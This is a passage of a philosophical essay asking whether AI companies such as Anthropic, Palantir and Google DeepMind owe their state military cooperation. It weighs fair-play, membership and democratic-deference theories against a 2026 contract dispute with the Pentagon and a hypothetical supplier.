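H. L. A. Hart gave the classic statement of the principle of fair play in 1955. He wrote that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, those who have submitted to the rules have a right to the same submission from those who have benefited. John Rawls took up the principle in 1964, but later decided that the duties most citizens owe a just state rest on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fair play as a duty people owe one another. On that account, a free-riding developer would wrong the taxpayers and soldiers who maintain the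 country's defences, and the state would at most be collecting what is due on their behalf.

Engineers do bear some of the costs, because they pay taxes, and well-paid engineers pay a lot. Karp and Zamiska have a stronger case about risk, since many of these engineers, they say, have never met anyone who has served. Palantir's summary proposes that the country consider moving away from an all-volunteer force and fight its next war only if everyone shares "the risk and the cost". Fairness is a respectable argument for such a law, but it does not show that people are cheating before the law exists. Hart's principle concerns restrictions that the rules impose, and the present rules require Americans to pay taxes and obey the law while the government pays volunteers to fight. A programmer who does not enlist is no more a free rider than someone who has never served on a jury because no court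 summoned her.

If Congress required AI developers to supply the army, fair play would give them a reason to comply, because the companies that complied would be carrying a burden for the rest. Fair play gives them no clear reason to accept a contract that the rules leave them free to decline.

Robert Nozick doubted that fair play can create obligations even this far. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to run it with music, news and stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, and after 138 days your turn arrives. Nozick thought you obviously need not give up your day. Otherwise people could put you in their debt by giving you things and demanding payment. The internet and satellite navigation look rather like the broadcasts, because the US government offered them to nearly everyone, and companies in Sweden and China use them too.

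Simmons distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it. In one example, Jones refuses to join his neighbours in digging a well, then sneaks out at night to take the water. Jones is a free rider because he makes an effort to get the water. National defence reaches people without any such effort. Simmons allows that people can accept even this sort of benefit if they think it worth the burdens it brings and know that it comes from a cooperative scheme. He thinks few citizens meet the second condition, because they tend to regard these benefits as bought from the government with their taxes.

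Companies fit Simmons's account of acceptance better than individuals do. People receive national defence without applying for it, but a firm that wants a research grant, a patent or a visa for a foreign engineer has to apply, and can work out whether the benefit is worth the cost. A developer that sought such help can hardly say that the state forced it on them. But the obligation this creates is limited. Jones, who takes water from his neighbours' well, owes them a share of the work on it, but he does not have to guard their houses. Similarly, the developer should keep to the rules of the scheme it joined, such as reporting its results or repaying money it misspent, but joining does not oblige it to help the state in unrelated ways.

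### Klosko's three conditions

George Klosko, who has defended fair play at greatest length, thinks people can owe a contribution for benefits they never accepted. The benefits must be worth the effort of providing them and "presumptively beneficial", meaning that anyone needs them for a satisfactory life, and the scheme must distribute benefits and burdens fairly. The standard example of a benefit that meets these conditions is defence against invasion, while Nozick's broadcasts are too trivial to qualify.

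An AI developer gets a lot from the state for what it pays. It depends on courts, police and the protection of the armed forces. The state also provides direct support, which is hard to total because grants, university salaries, purchases and tax deductions come out of separate budgets. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress set aside about $39 billion to encourage chip factories in the United States, which helps developers indirectly. Tax law helps more directly. Gardner (2026), in *Palantir Pays Zero Federal Income Tax Despite Explosive Growth*, calculates that a new rule on research expenses cut Palantir's 2025 tax bill by more than $400 million. Part of that tax is probably only postponed, because the rule lets companies deduct at once what they would otherwise deduct over several years. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic does not belong on this list because it was payment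 for work.

So the first condition holds for the scheme as a whole. It might stop holding if the state asked for too much, such as requiring Larkfield to give up its civilian business to serve the ministry. Anthropic's case is harder to judge because lifting a contract term would impose almost no burden except acting against a scruple. Not counting scruples as burdens would let a scheme ask a pacifist to do anything that took little effort or money, but counting them would let people shrink their share by objecting strongly enough.

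Most of the benefits that Karp and Zamiska describe in their history fail the second condition. Research subsidies helped to make some people rich, but nobody needs one to live a satisfactory life. Klosko does let a state require contributions to less essential goods, such as roads, when it needs them to provide essential ones, and some military research would qualify. That would oblige people to help pay for the research, but it would not oblige those who later profited from it to supply the army.

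Defence clearly meets the condition, but not every weapon necessarily does. An army might protect the country well without autonomous weapons, and it is hard to see how every American could need mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could answer that elected governments should judge what defence requires, but that answer rests on democratic authority rather than fairness.

Klosko's third condition, that burdens be shared fairly, is the most awkward for the industry. *At Least 88 Profitable U.S. Corporations Paid Zero Federal Income Tax* (Gardner and Marasini, 2026) puts those companies' 2025 profits at $105 billion. According to a Thomson Reuters report on the same research, one tax break alone, the immediate write-off of capital investments, saved $11.4 billion. If large companies use the state's protection and leave others to pay for it, the burdens are probably not fair. Klosko's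 theory would then weaken everyone's obligation, including that of people who pay in full. The natural remedy is to make the companies pay more.

Simmons replies to Klosko that modern states are too large and impersonal to count as cooperative schemes. This seems overstated, since strangers can share a burden without knowing one another. He also argues that Klosko's theory is a "disguised Natural Duty theory", because it really rests on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods to the people nearby. If he is right about this, the soldiers' and taxpayers' sacrifices matter less than the need for protection, and a developer's obligations depend on how badly the country needs its help.

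### Ten firms and one skilled supplier

A firm's share of the cost is different from its suitability for the work. Suppose ten equally wealthy firms, one of them Larkfield, benefit equally from a coastal defence system that an outside contractor will build for 100. A fair share is 10 each. Larkfield then turns out to have the software and staff to build the same system for 30.

| Arrangement | Net cost to Larkfield | Cost to each of the other nine | Total cost |
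|---|---|---|---|
| An outside contractor builds it | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Larkfield builds it unpaid | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Larkfield builds it and the others pay it 27 in all | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Larkfield builds it and the others pay it 90 in all | −60 (a profit) | 10 | 30 |

Larkfield's skill is a good reason to offer it the job, since that saves 70, but not to make it do the job for nothing. It would then bear three times its original share, while the other nine would be free riders, paying nothing. If the nine pay Larkfield a total of between 20 and 90, no firm bears more than its original 10. Splitting the saving equally means a payment of 27, and a hard bargainer might get close to 90. Fairness probably favours a payment nearer 27, but Larkfield would not be cheating anyone if it asked for more.

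If Larkfield turns the job down, it still owes its 10. The others may be annoyed to lose a saving of up to about 7.8 each, but Larkfield has not shifted any of its share onto them. When the shared pipes burst in a block of flats, a plumber who lives there owes her part of the bill, but she has no duty to spend her Saturday fixing them, although it would be kind of her to offer.

If nobody but Larkfield can do the work, the others cannot buy protection at any price, and a refusal leaves all ten exposed. Fair play still implies only that Larkfield should not carry more than its share of the cost. A duty to rescue people in danger might require it to build the system anyway, and the others would then owe it payment. Anthropic was not in that position in February 2026, because OpenAI and other developers were willing to sell to the Pentagon. It is unclear, though, how comparable their models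 were to Claude.

The example also shows why Hudson is right about lucrative contracts. A supplier that earns 60 from the work has contributed nothing towards the cost, however useful its product is. A contract counts as a contribution only to the extent that the firm gives something up, perhaps by charging less than it could get elsewhere. Anthropic's unpaid work on securing critical software is a clearer contribution than any sale at the market price.

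### Whether taxes settle the account

Governments already collect most people's share of the cost of defence through taxes. If Simmons is right that people see public benefits as purchases, then people who have paid their taxes owe the government no free services, just as customers who have paid a shop owe it no labour. Defenders of fair play reject this comparison because people pay according to their income, not their use of public benefits. They regard the taxes themselves as the fair share. On either view, a developer that pays its taxes in full has done its part unless the law requires something more.

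Palantir is in a weak position to make this argument. Gardner reports that it made $1.5 billion in the United States in 2025 and paid no federal income tax, for the third profitable year in a row. At the standard rate of 21 percent, it would have owed about $330 million. Common Dreams cites a study by a tax research group and a federation of public service unions that puts its worldwide income tax at 1.4 percent of profits. The company replies that its employees pay income tax on the shares they receive as pay, often at a higher rate than a company would. That could mean the state loses less than these figures suggest. But those taxes come out of the employees' pay and count as the employees' share of the cost, so the company would be counting the same payment twice if it also claimed them as its own share.

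Palantir has apparently broken no law, since Congress wrote the deduction to encourage research. Hart's principle may require no more than following the rules. Klosko's third condition also sets a standard for the rules themselves, and a company that believes it owes the country a moral debt has reason to support rules under which it would pay tax. It could also give money to the US Treasury, which accepts gifts. Many AI developers have a simpler excuse, which is that they have not yet made a profit to be taxed. That is a reason to expect more from them later, but it does not turn the unpaid amount into a duty to build weapons.

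### Other creditors

If benefits create debts, developers owe them to many countries. Karp and Zamiska describe how President Eisenhower called on the physicist Hans Bethe after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, but Bethe was born and educated in Germany. Greer observes that the science behind America's earlier industrial rise was also international. Modern AI depends heavily on neural network research that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did in Canada, partly with Canadian public money. An engineer who took her degree at a public university in India before moving to California has benefited from both countries.

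Developers also owe something to the people whose writing, pictures and code trained their models. Few of these people meant to help, so Simmons's conditions for gratitude may not hold. But developers sought out and took this material, much as Jones took the water, and they had no right to take some of it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but most people whose work was used to train the models have received nothing.

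A developer with debts to others can still owe one to the United States, but those other debts make it harder to argue that the American government has first claim, or that it is owed weapons. Some of them could even be reasons to refuse. Millions of Americans wrote the posts and articles that developers used, and a developer that feels it owes them something has a reason not to let its model be used to spy on them. Dessauer, who admires Karp and Zamiska's book, notes that it leaves open when refusing to cooperate with the government might itself be patriotic. Someone who thinks that a developer's own country still comes first needs an argument that doesn't rest on benefits, perhaps that the company or its engineers belong to that country in a way they do not belong to any other.

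## Membership: which state a multinational developer and its staff belong to

An associative obligation is a duty someone has by being a member of a group, such as a family or a political community. If citizens have such duties, they can owe their country help without having promised it anything or accepted any benefit from it. Ronald Dworkin defined these duties in 1986 as the "special responsibilities social practice attaches to membership in some biological or social group". *Why a Hedgehog Cannot Have Political Obligations* (2020) quotes this definition and criticises it. Members need not have chosen to join. On this view, a citizen has duties to the country she was born in, just as a daughter has duties to parents she did not choose.

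Membership easily solves the problem of particularity, because people belong to their own state and not to other, equally good ones. A father need not prove that his children are better than the neighbours' before he feeds them, and an American who helps to defend the United States need not show that it is more just than Sweden.

### Families and strangers

John Horton argues that a state resembles a family, since most people are born into both and both shape their sense of who they are. He thinks neither family duties nor political duties need support from a deeper moral principle. As Brewer-Davis notes, he claims only to offer an "intelligible and plausible way of understanding" political obligation. Horton (2007) allows that people can sometimes reasonably reject their membership of a state. But membership is hard to give up altogether, and he quotes Samuel Scheffler's remark that "we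 can never wipe the slate entirely clean".

Diane Jeske objects that fellow citizens are mostly strangers. Family duties seem to depend on affection, personal contact and knowledge of one another's character, and an engineer in Seattle has none of these with most people in Ohio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. The first is that people do care specially about their compatriots. Many are ashamed of their own country's war crimes, for example, but only appalled by another country's. The second is that a good friendship may require intimacy even if a good political community does not. Members of a lifeboat crew, for example, can owe one another a great deal without being close.

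The second reply is stronger, but anyone who relies on it has to say what makes a political community valuable. Horton's answer is order and security, while Dworkin's is that the community treats all its members with equal concern and respect. Both answers also bear on whether unjust states can create such duties. Simmons and Wellman object that order or justice, rather than membership, would then be the source of the duty. Scheffler and Horton respond that a duty can depend on a condition without that condition being its source. For example, a promise binds the speaker only if nobody extracted it by threats, but the duty still comes from the promise. That seems right, so the objection does not defeat the theory.

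### Joint commitment among millions

Margaret Gilbert instead explains membership through joint commitment, which means that people have together committed themselves to doing something as a body. According to *Joint Commitment*, a review of one of her books, her favourite examples are small activities such as two people walking together or painting a room. If one walker turns off without a word, the other can fairly complain, and Gilbert thinks this is because they have a joint commitment. For her, a political society is a large group with a joint commitment to uphold its governing rules.

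Millions of strangers can have such a commitment if they meet four conditions, which Lefkowitz lists in a review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation* that has the same title as the book. They must share a description of themselves, such as "Americans". Each must be ready to commit with all the others under that description, and must have expressed this readiness. All this must be common knowledge among them. Gilbert accepts that only evidence can show whether a given country meets these conditions.

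Gilbert's view that coerced agreements are binding also covers joint commitments. In her example, a burglar named Carol makes Jack promise at gunpoint not to call the police. If he calls them, Carol can at least cite his promise, whereas a burglar who had extracted no promise would sound absurd complaining about the call. Lefkowitz replies that the promise makes Carol's complaint intelligible but gives Jack no reason to keep quiet. If he is right, Hegseth's talk of "betrayal" may show that he saw Anthropic as party to a commitment, but it doesn't show that the company had any reason to honor it.

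### Who decides what a member owes

Membership supports a civic duty better than consent or fair play does. Consent obliges people only to do what they agreed to, and fair play only to bear their share of the costs. Membership can require more, just as a son who pays for his father's care home should also visit him. Scheffler holds that members have reason to do their part in sustaining the group, and that the group's norms and ideals determine how much that is. So if Americans expect their technology firms to help arm the country, a firm that belongs to the country has a reason to help, whatever the law says.

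It is hard to find out what the group expects. *Why a Hedgehog Cannot Have Political Obligations* argues that associative obligation cannot account for precise moral duties, and military AI is a good illustration. Horton says that laws define the terms on which citizens associate. Customs can add to the law, as when Americans think that good citizens vote although no law requires it. But nobody could work out from a general expectation of loyalty whether a developer must license its model for autonomous weapons.

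A more specific custom may be forming. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed deals with the Pentagon and that only Anthropic had refused. But firms also sign contracts for the money, and a common practice becomes a norm only when members criticise those who depart from it and generally accept such criticism as fair. Hegseth did criticise Anthropic, but former service secretaries took its side in court. Karp and Zamiska's complaint that Silicon Valley has lost its sense of duty to the country also counts against the existence of a norm.

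They could reply that Scheffler mentions ideals as well as norms, and that they are calling engineers back to an American ideal. That is a fair use of the theory, but limiting government power is also an American ideal, and a developer that keeps its model out of mass surveillance can claim to uphold it.

If a defence secretary's wishes counted as the nation's norms when citizens disagree like this, what members owe would change with each appointment, without any vote in Congress. If only the law counts, the membership theory becomes a theory of obedience to the law again, and Anthropic broke no norm by refusing new contract terms. Gilbert's theory leads to much the same result. Americans may have a joint commitment to uphold their constitution, but they can hardly have one about supplying autonomous weapons, because it is common knowledge that many of them object.

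A member should still contribute to the common defence in some way, take its government's requests seriously and explain itself when it refuses. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon, negotiated for months and published its reasons for refusing.

### Whether a company can identify with a nation

Horton later added that members must identify with their state and acknowledge its authority. A company can easily acknowledge a state's authority by obeying the law and accepting court rulings. It has no feelings, but it could still identify with its country if identification requires only a settled policy, as List and Pettit's account of group agents suggests. It would do so by regularly putting the country's interests ahead of its own profits. Palantir's public declarations of loyalty are poor evidence of this, because loyalty to the Pentagon is also good for its business.

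A company's policy of loyalty to a state, even a sincere one, is less lasting than a citizen's national identity, because the board or a new owner can quickly drop it. Governments that want a company to stay loyal therefore tend to rely on law. For instance, a special share in BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, lets the British government block changes to the rules that keep the company under British control. Most AI developers have no such tie, and some have foreign governments among their owners. Anthropic's investors, for example, include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar.

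Having users worldwide raises a further problem, which Scheffler called the distributive objection. Duties to fellow members can come at the expense of outsiders, who never agreed to the arrangement. Horton and Windeknecht's *Associative Political Obligations and the Distributive Objection* discusses the problem in connection with global poverty. It rejects the more extreme versions of the objection but accepts that serious tensions will sometimes remain. Anthropic's policy is a small example, since it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence, although many of Claude's users live abroad. That partiality makes sense if the company belongs to the United States. But if it owes the same to all its users, or to humanity, as its charter suggests, it has to explain why it gave this protection only to Americans.

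### DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the leading developers to assign to one country. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who are British, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander, founded it in London in 2010. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that the American investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of its initial £2 million. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026) reports that more than half of a $25 million round in 2013 came from the Hong Kong tycoon Li Ka-shing. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million, and Hassabis insisted that the laboratory stay in London.

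TIME reported in 2024 that Google had also accepted a condition from DeepMind's leaders that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Hodson describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) the laboratory built. His account of the contract's force relies on one anonymous source, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it.

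These protections disappeared in stages. The ethics board met only once, according to TIME, and Google replaced it with company-wide AI principles, dating from 2018, that ruled out building weapons but not selling to armed forces. In 2021 DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more independence. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other AI division, Google Brain, and by 2024 its cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces. According to a timeline by Andreas Kirsch in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the laboratory, Google dropped its exclusions on weapons and surveillance in 2025 and signed a Pentagon contract in 2026.

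EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named Google on 1 May as one of eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks. Hassabis maintains that Google's principles have not changed. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over the deal, replies that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that removed the ban on weapons. On the reported facts, Turner is right, at least about the written principles.

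Google made the 2014 promise to DeepMind's leaders, so the promise could not have excused either company from a valid British or American order. But it does suggest how the founders saw their company, because it covered every army, including Britain's. If DeepMind had a member's duty to help defend Britain, its founders had obtained a promise that ruled out some of the most useful help it could give.

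The sale also shows how badly the family comparison fits a company. If ownership decides which nation a company belongs to, DeepMind became American when it was sold, though its staff kept the same offices and nationalities. If location decides, it stayed British, but its owner in California could sell its work to the Pentagon. In 2024 one employee told TIME that military contracts were not "really our decision any more". That weakens the case for treating the laboratory as an agent with its own loyalty. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and Huxiu reports that the laboratory will have no separate one and that Google will absorb it fully. Enikos' *Google* (2026) reports that he became chief scientist in a reorganisation by Alphabet, Google's parent. Any duty of membership that falls on a company here must now fall on Alphabet, which is American.

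Even if Google owed the Pentagon cooperation, it would not follow that its staff in London owed the Pentagon anything. To a British engineer, the US military is a foreign force, though an allied one. She might think that helping an ally is part of defending Britain, but it would be for Britain to expect this of her, not Google or the Pentagon. Sofia Liguori, an Italian living in London, resigned over Google's American and Israeli military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Membership could give her duties to Italy, and perhaps some to Britain as a long-term resident, but none to the United States.

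Some defenders of military work appeal to a loyalty wider than loyalty to one state. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that Google can "work with Western democracies" without giving in to everything President Trump demands. An alliance of democracies has some shared norms, and perhaps its citizens can be members of it in a loose sense. But loyalty to democracies in general gives a developer as much reason to help Denmark as the United States, so it loses what made membership attractive, which was the tie to one particular state.

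### Staff and firms with more than one state

DeepMind's history is unusual, but its mix of nationalities is not. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, some of these people have since become American citizens, and the figures are four years old. Even so, an argument from citizenship probably does not apply to a large part of the workforce that Karp and Zamiska want to recruit.

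The membership argument could also favour other governments. If American engineers should put their country first, a French engineer in the same office may put France first. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so if members owe their country whatever its norms require, a Chinese engineer in California may have a duty to help Beijing. Most membership theorists could avoid this conclusion by saying that the Chinese state is too unjust to create such duties, or that the engineer has left that community behind. But the first answer is harder to give for an engineer from Italy or India, and the second makes membership depend on choice.

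People can usually obey two states by following each one's laws on its own territory. Suppose the American government ordered Alphabet to adapt a model for a war that Britain opposed, and Britain forbade anyone in London to work on it. The London staff should obey British law, and Alphabet could move the project to California. The conflict would be unavoidable only if the work needed the London team. Companies already face such conflicts over trade. The European Union forbids European firms to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran and Cuba, so a firm that does business in both Europe and the United States may have to break one of the two laws.

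When two states make conflicting demands on a company, membership settles which to obey only if the company belongs more to one state than to the other. But a company may be registered in one country, headquartered in another, owned by people in a third and staffed mostly in a fourth. Some Christian thinkers once faced a similar problem with rulers who claimed authority from God, and held that when two rulers gave conflicting commands, a Christian could obey the one whose commands better fitted true Christianity. A multinational could likewise obey the state whose demand it thinks more just. But its reason would then be the justice of the demand, and a company that belonged to neither state would have the same reason.

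## The duty to support just institutions and defer to democratic decisions

A company that belongs to no state in particular may still owe something to just states. Natural duties, such as the duty not to be cruel, do not depend on any promise, benefit or membership. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls added a duty of justice to these, which requires people to "support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

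Rawls's duty to support just institutions does not single out supplying the army, let alone on the army's terms. Critics of a developer that refuses military work might appeal to this duty because supporting institutions sounds like more than complying with them, which means obeying the law. Rawls did think that people should also help to create just institutions that do not yet exist, if they can do so without much sacrifice. But a developer can support its country's institutions in many ways, such as paying tax, giving honest evidence to a legislative committee or accepting court rulings it dislikes, and the duty is a reason to do some of these things.

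Rawls ties people to their own state by limiting the duty to just institutions that "apply to us". Simmons, who thinks the duty favours no particular state, objects that a state's claim to jurisdiction over someone is only a social fact. Jeremy Waldron replies that people who live close together interact so often that they need common rules. Anna Stilz replies that justice is a way of treating people, not a good to produce wherever one can produce the most, and that citizens of a liberal democracy treat one another justly by following the law they share. Simmons answered in 2013 that one liberal democracy could then take over another by force, give the inhabitants full citizenship and immediately be owed their obedience. That is a serious problem for Stilz, but it matters less for a company, which chooses where to open its offices. DeepMind's engineers in London affect the people around them,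 so on Waldron's view they should follow British law, whichever country their employer belongs to.

### Why people who disagree need a common procedure

Rawls's duty is hard to apply when people disagree about what justice requires. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argues for majority voting in such cases. If people must settle on one course of action, he sees no reasonable basis for a procedure that gives one side more weight than the other.

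According to Thomas Christiano, honest people go on disagreeing because they have different talents and backgrounds, give their own interests too much weight, and make mistakes. Someone who imposes his own idea of justice will therefore probably favour people like himself without noticing. Others have an interest in correcting for his bias and in having him treat them as equals. Christiano argues that only democratic institutions protect these interests in a way that everyone can see. An AI executive may have thought harder about autonomous weapons than most members of Congress. But she may also underrate the dangers to soldiers, whom she seldom meets, just as a general may underrate the value of privacy.

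Stilz reaches a similar conclusion from Kant. She thinks people are free when they have a secure sphere in which nobody else can impose his will on them, and that people destroy this sphere when they privately enforce their own opinions. Law avoids this only if it gives everyone equal rights, considers everyone's interests equally and gives a voice to everyone it coerces. The last condition makes the argument harder to apply to AI companies, because many of their engineers are foreigners without a vote. Daniel Viehoff argues that people who have to cooperate treat one another as equals only if none of them uses superior power to set the terms. A developer that exploited its technical lead to dictate to an elected government would violate this ideal, and so would an official who threatened to ruin a company unless it signed a contract.

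Not everyone accepts that votes create duties. The philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a group at a bar who vote that one of them will pay for everybody's drinks. That person seems to have no duty to pay, although the vote was fair. Democratic theorists can reply that a majority has authority only over matters that people must settle together, and the group could have paid separately. By that standard, citizens must decide together whether their army uses autonomous weapons, because a country has one army. They do not usually have to decide together whether Larkfield, the hypothetical maker of video search software, will sell them, because the army can carry out the voters' decision even if firms give different answers.

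### Raz's test

Joseph Raz based authority on good judgement and coordination rather than on equality. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons she already has by obeying him than by judging for herself. A walker who wants to get home alive should follow a mountain guide who reads the snow better than she does, even across a slope that looks dangerous to her, because she would lose the benefit of his skill if she obeyed only when she agreed. The guide has no authority over her career, where he has no such expertise.

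A government may pass the test for some people but not for others. Raz suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority over the safety of drugs. A developer may likewise know more than a defence ministry about how its model fails, but the ministry knows more about the enemy. The ministry can also have authority where it knows no more than anyone else, if everyone does better by following a single plan. Larkfield should therefore follow the ministry's rules about which radio frequencies drones may use, but it has less reason to trust the ministry's opinion that the software can tell soldiers from farmers.

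Raz later added that in some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is one example, and choosing whether to build weapons may be another. This exception applies better to engineers than to companies, which have no lives of their own to lead. Democratic theorists also object that a competent dictator could pass Raz's test, while a fair but inept democracy might not.

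### The argument from democratic control

Anthropic's critics rarely mention these philosophers, but their best argument depends on the same concern about private judgement. Nathan Leamer, who runs the non-profit Build American AI, made it in The Washington Times (2026) shortly before Anthropic's public refusal. He wrote that elected leaders and their appointees bear responsibility for the use of force, and that they answer to voters while contractors do not. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, thinks that a defence company which goes beyond the law in choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy", as Fortune (2026) reports. The argument runs as follows:

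1. In a democracy, people who answer to voters should control the use of armed force.
2. Suppliers do not answer to voters.
3. A supplier that sets conditions on how the armed forces use its product takes part of that control.
4. So suppliers should not set such conditions.

Christiano's account of bias gives a good reason for voters' representatives to control armed force. Suppliers must obey the laws those representatives make, but voters cannot dismiss a supplier's chief executive. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the conditions a supplier sets on the use of its systems amount to control of armed force.

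Luckey's best argument that developers owe this cooperation concerns interpretation. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who defends Anthropic, reports his point that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that reserved those decisions for itself would be making military policy. But a contract can leave them to the armed forces, subject to a court's review, which gives the supplier no more power than any party to an ordinary contract. Luckey's point is a reason to draft conditions on military use carefully, and perhaps to prefer simple ones.

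### Whether declining to sell is a way of ruling

Leamer contrasts Anthropic with the Ford Motor Company, which built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant in Michigan during the Second World War and never asked to review the target lists. Ford is an odd example, because in 1940, before the United States entered the war, Henry Ford refused to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines that were mostly meant for Britain. Packard, another car maker, built them instead. Ford's isolationism may have been foolish, but it did not give him control over American or British policy.

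If a firm declines to sell to the army, the army has the same choices it would have had if the firm did not exist, and if the firm sells with conditions, the army has more. If Larkfield may refuse to sell without usurping anyone's power, it seems strange that it would usurp power by offering its software for everything except unconfirmed strikes. But this argument fails once the army depends on the supplier. An army that has built its air defences around Larkfield's software and given up the alternatives is worse off if Larkfield adds a condition than if the firm had never existed. A supplier should therefore state its limits before the army comes to rely on it and should not add new ones later.

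Wiblin argues that Luckey's phrase "believe in democracy" conflates the idea that elected leaders should run the army with the idea that companies should do what elected leaders want. He thinks democracy includes freedom from forced cooperation, and that in China and North Korea nobody can refuse the state. He is right about compulsion, but a legal right to refuse does not show that refusing is right. Luckey can accept all this and still think that Anthropic used its freedom badly, just as someone can use the right to vote to support a corrupt candidate.

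Luckey's view also has awkward consequences outside the arms trade. Miklian recalls in *Courage as Currency* that hundreds of multinationals left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Many went further than the sanctions required, and few people accused them of seizing control of foreign policy. Luckey could say that his rule covers only defence companies, since their products are used to kill. That is a fair distinction, but then what matters is how much influence a supplier has on the armed forces, which varies from case to case.

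### One able supplier or five

Suppose Larkfield insists that a human confirm each target, but four equally good competitors do not. The ministry can still decide to use autonomous drones, and Larkfield has only declined to make them. If Larkfield is the only capable supplier, its condition limits what the army can do until the ministry finds or builds a substitute. Viehoff's ideal then counts against Larkfield, because the company is using its greater power to set the terms. Many countries already require monopolies such as railways and power companies to serve everyone on reasonable terms.

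Suppliers that act alike can have a similar effect. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer joined more than twenty others that had stopped selling their products for executions, although executions were lawful and elected legislatures had approved them. Some American states had to postpone executions, while others found new suppliers or passed laws allowing other methods, such as nitrogen gas. The companies made a lawful policy slower and more expensive to carry out, but the legislatures kept the final decision.

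The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, but it could not switch at once. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that the department had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so it would have had some AI even if every large company had refused. Yet Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, cites news reports that Claude was still US Central Command's main AI tool during the strikes on Iran in March, after the president's ban, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports the Pentagon's chief technology officer's confirmation that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic by September, so replacing Claude took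 roughly half a year.

Anthropic could have had real power over the Pentagon during that half year if it had threatened to withdraw. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal will change what an army can decide. The paper cites procurement guidance that recommends control over model versions, a right to return to an earlier one, and tests before any new one enters service. These measures protect an army against surprises and still let a supplier state its limits in advance. According to Wiblin, the existing contract prevented Anthropic from suddenly cutting the military off.

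A sole supplier should be more willing to give way to the government than a firm with four competitors, and should accept more supervision. But supervising monopolies is a job for legislatures and courts. If only one firm could supply the systems needed to defend the coast, the legislature could reasonably pass a law requiring it to sell them at a fair price and allowing it to take objections to a judge. Being the only supplier would not oblige the firm to sign whatever contract the ministry drafted.

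### Who speaks for the people

Luckey wants decisions about the use of weapons to be "in the hands of the people". But the demand that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" came from a memo by Hegseth, whom voters did not elect. Defenders of the memo can fairly say that voters elected the president who chose him, and that Congress cannot vote on every clause in every contract. A defence secretary has authority to decide what the Pentagon will buy. Anthropic accepted this, and its public statement called the choice of contractors the department's "prerogative".

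The memo could not settle what a supplier owed. Waldron and Christiano defend deference to decisions, most clearly statutes, that citizens reach through a procedure in which they have an equal say. A secretary's instruction has democratic authority only within the powers that the law gives him, and the memo told officials which terms to seek. The federal judge who ruled for Anthropic in August concluded that the penalties that followed went beyond those powers. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) took that ruling as a warning about officials who make "flimsy allegations" of security threats against businesses.

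The government may soon have better authority for its demand. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that federal officials are drafting procurement rules that would require AI vendors to permit every lawful government use and bar them from later withdrawing that permission. Such rules will deserve more deference than a memo if officials adopt them openly, after hearing objections. Firms that want to sell to the government will then have to accept the rules, but the rules will not oblige any firm to sell.

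Wiblin instead cites a poll of Americans by YouGov and The Economist, in which those who wanted AI companies to be able to limit military uses outnumbered those who would let the military use the systems without restriction by nearly two to one. This weakens the claim that the Pentagon was carrying out the people's wishes. But the poll does not give Anthropic a democratic mandate, because people answer polls without hearing both sides and the results are not binding. Those who wanted a democratic decision could have gone to Congress. More than thirty former senior defence officials and technology policy experts asked it to scrutinise the threatened designation, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*.

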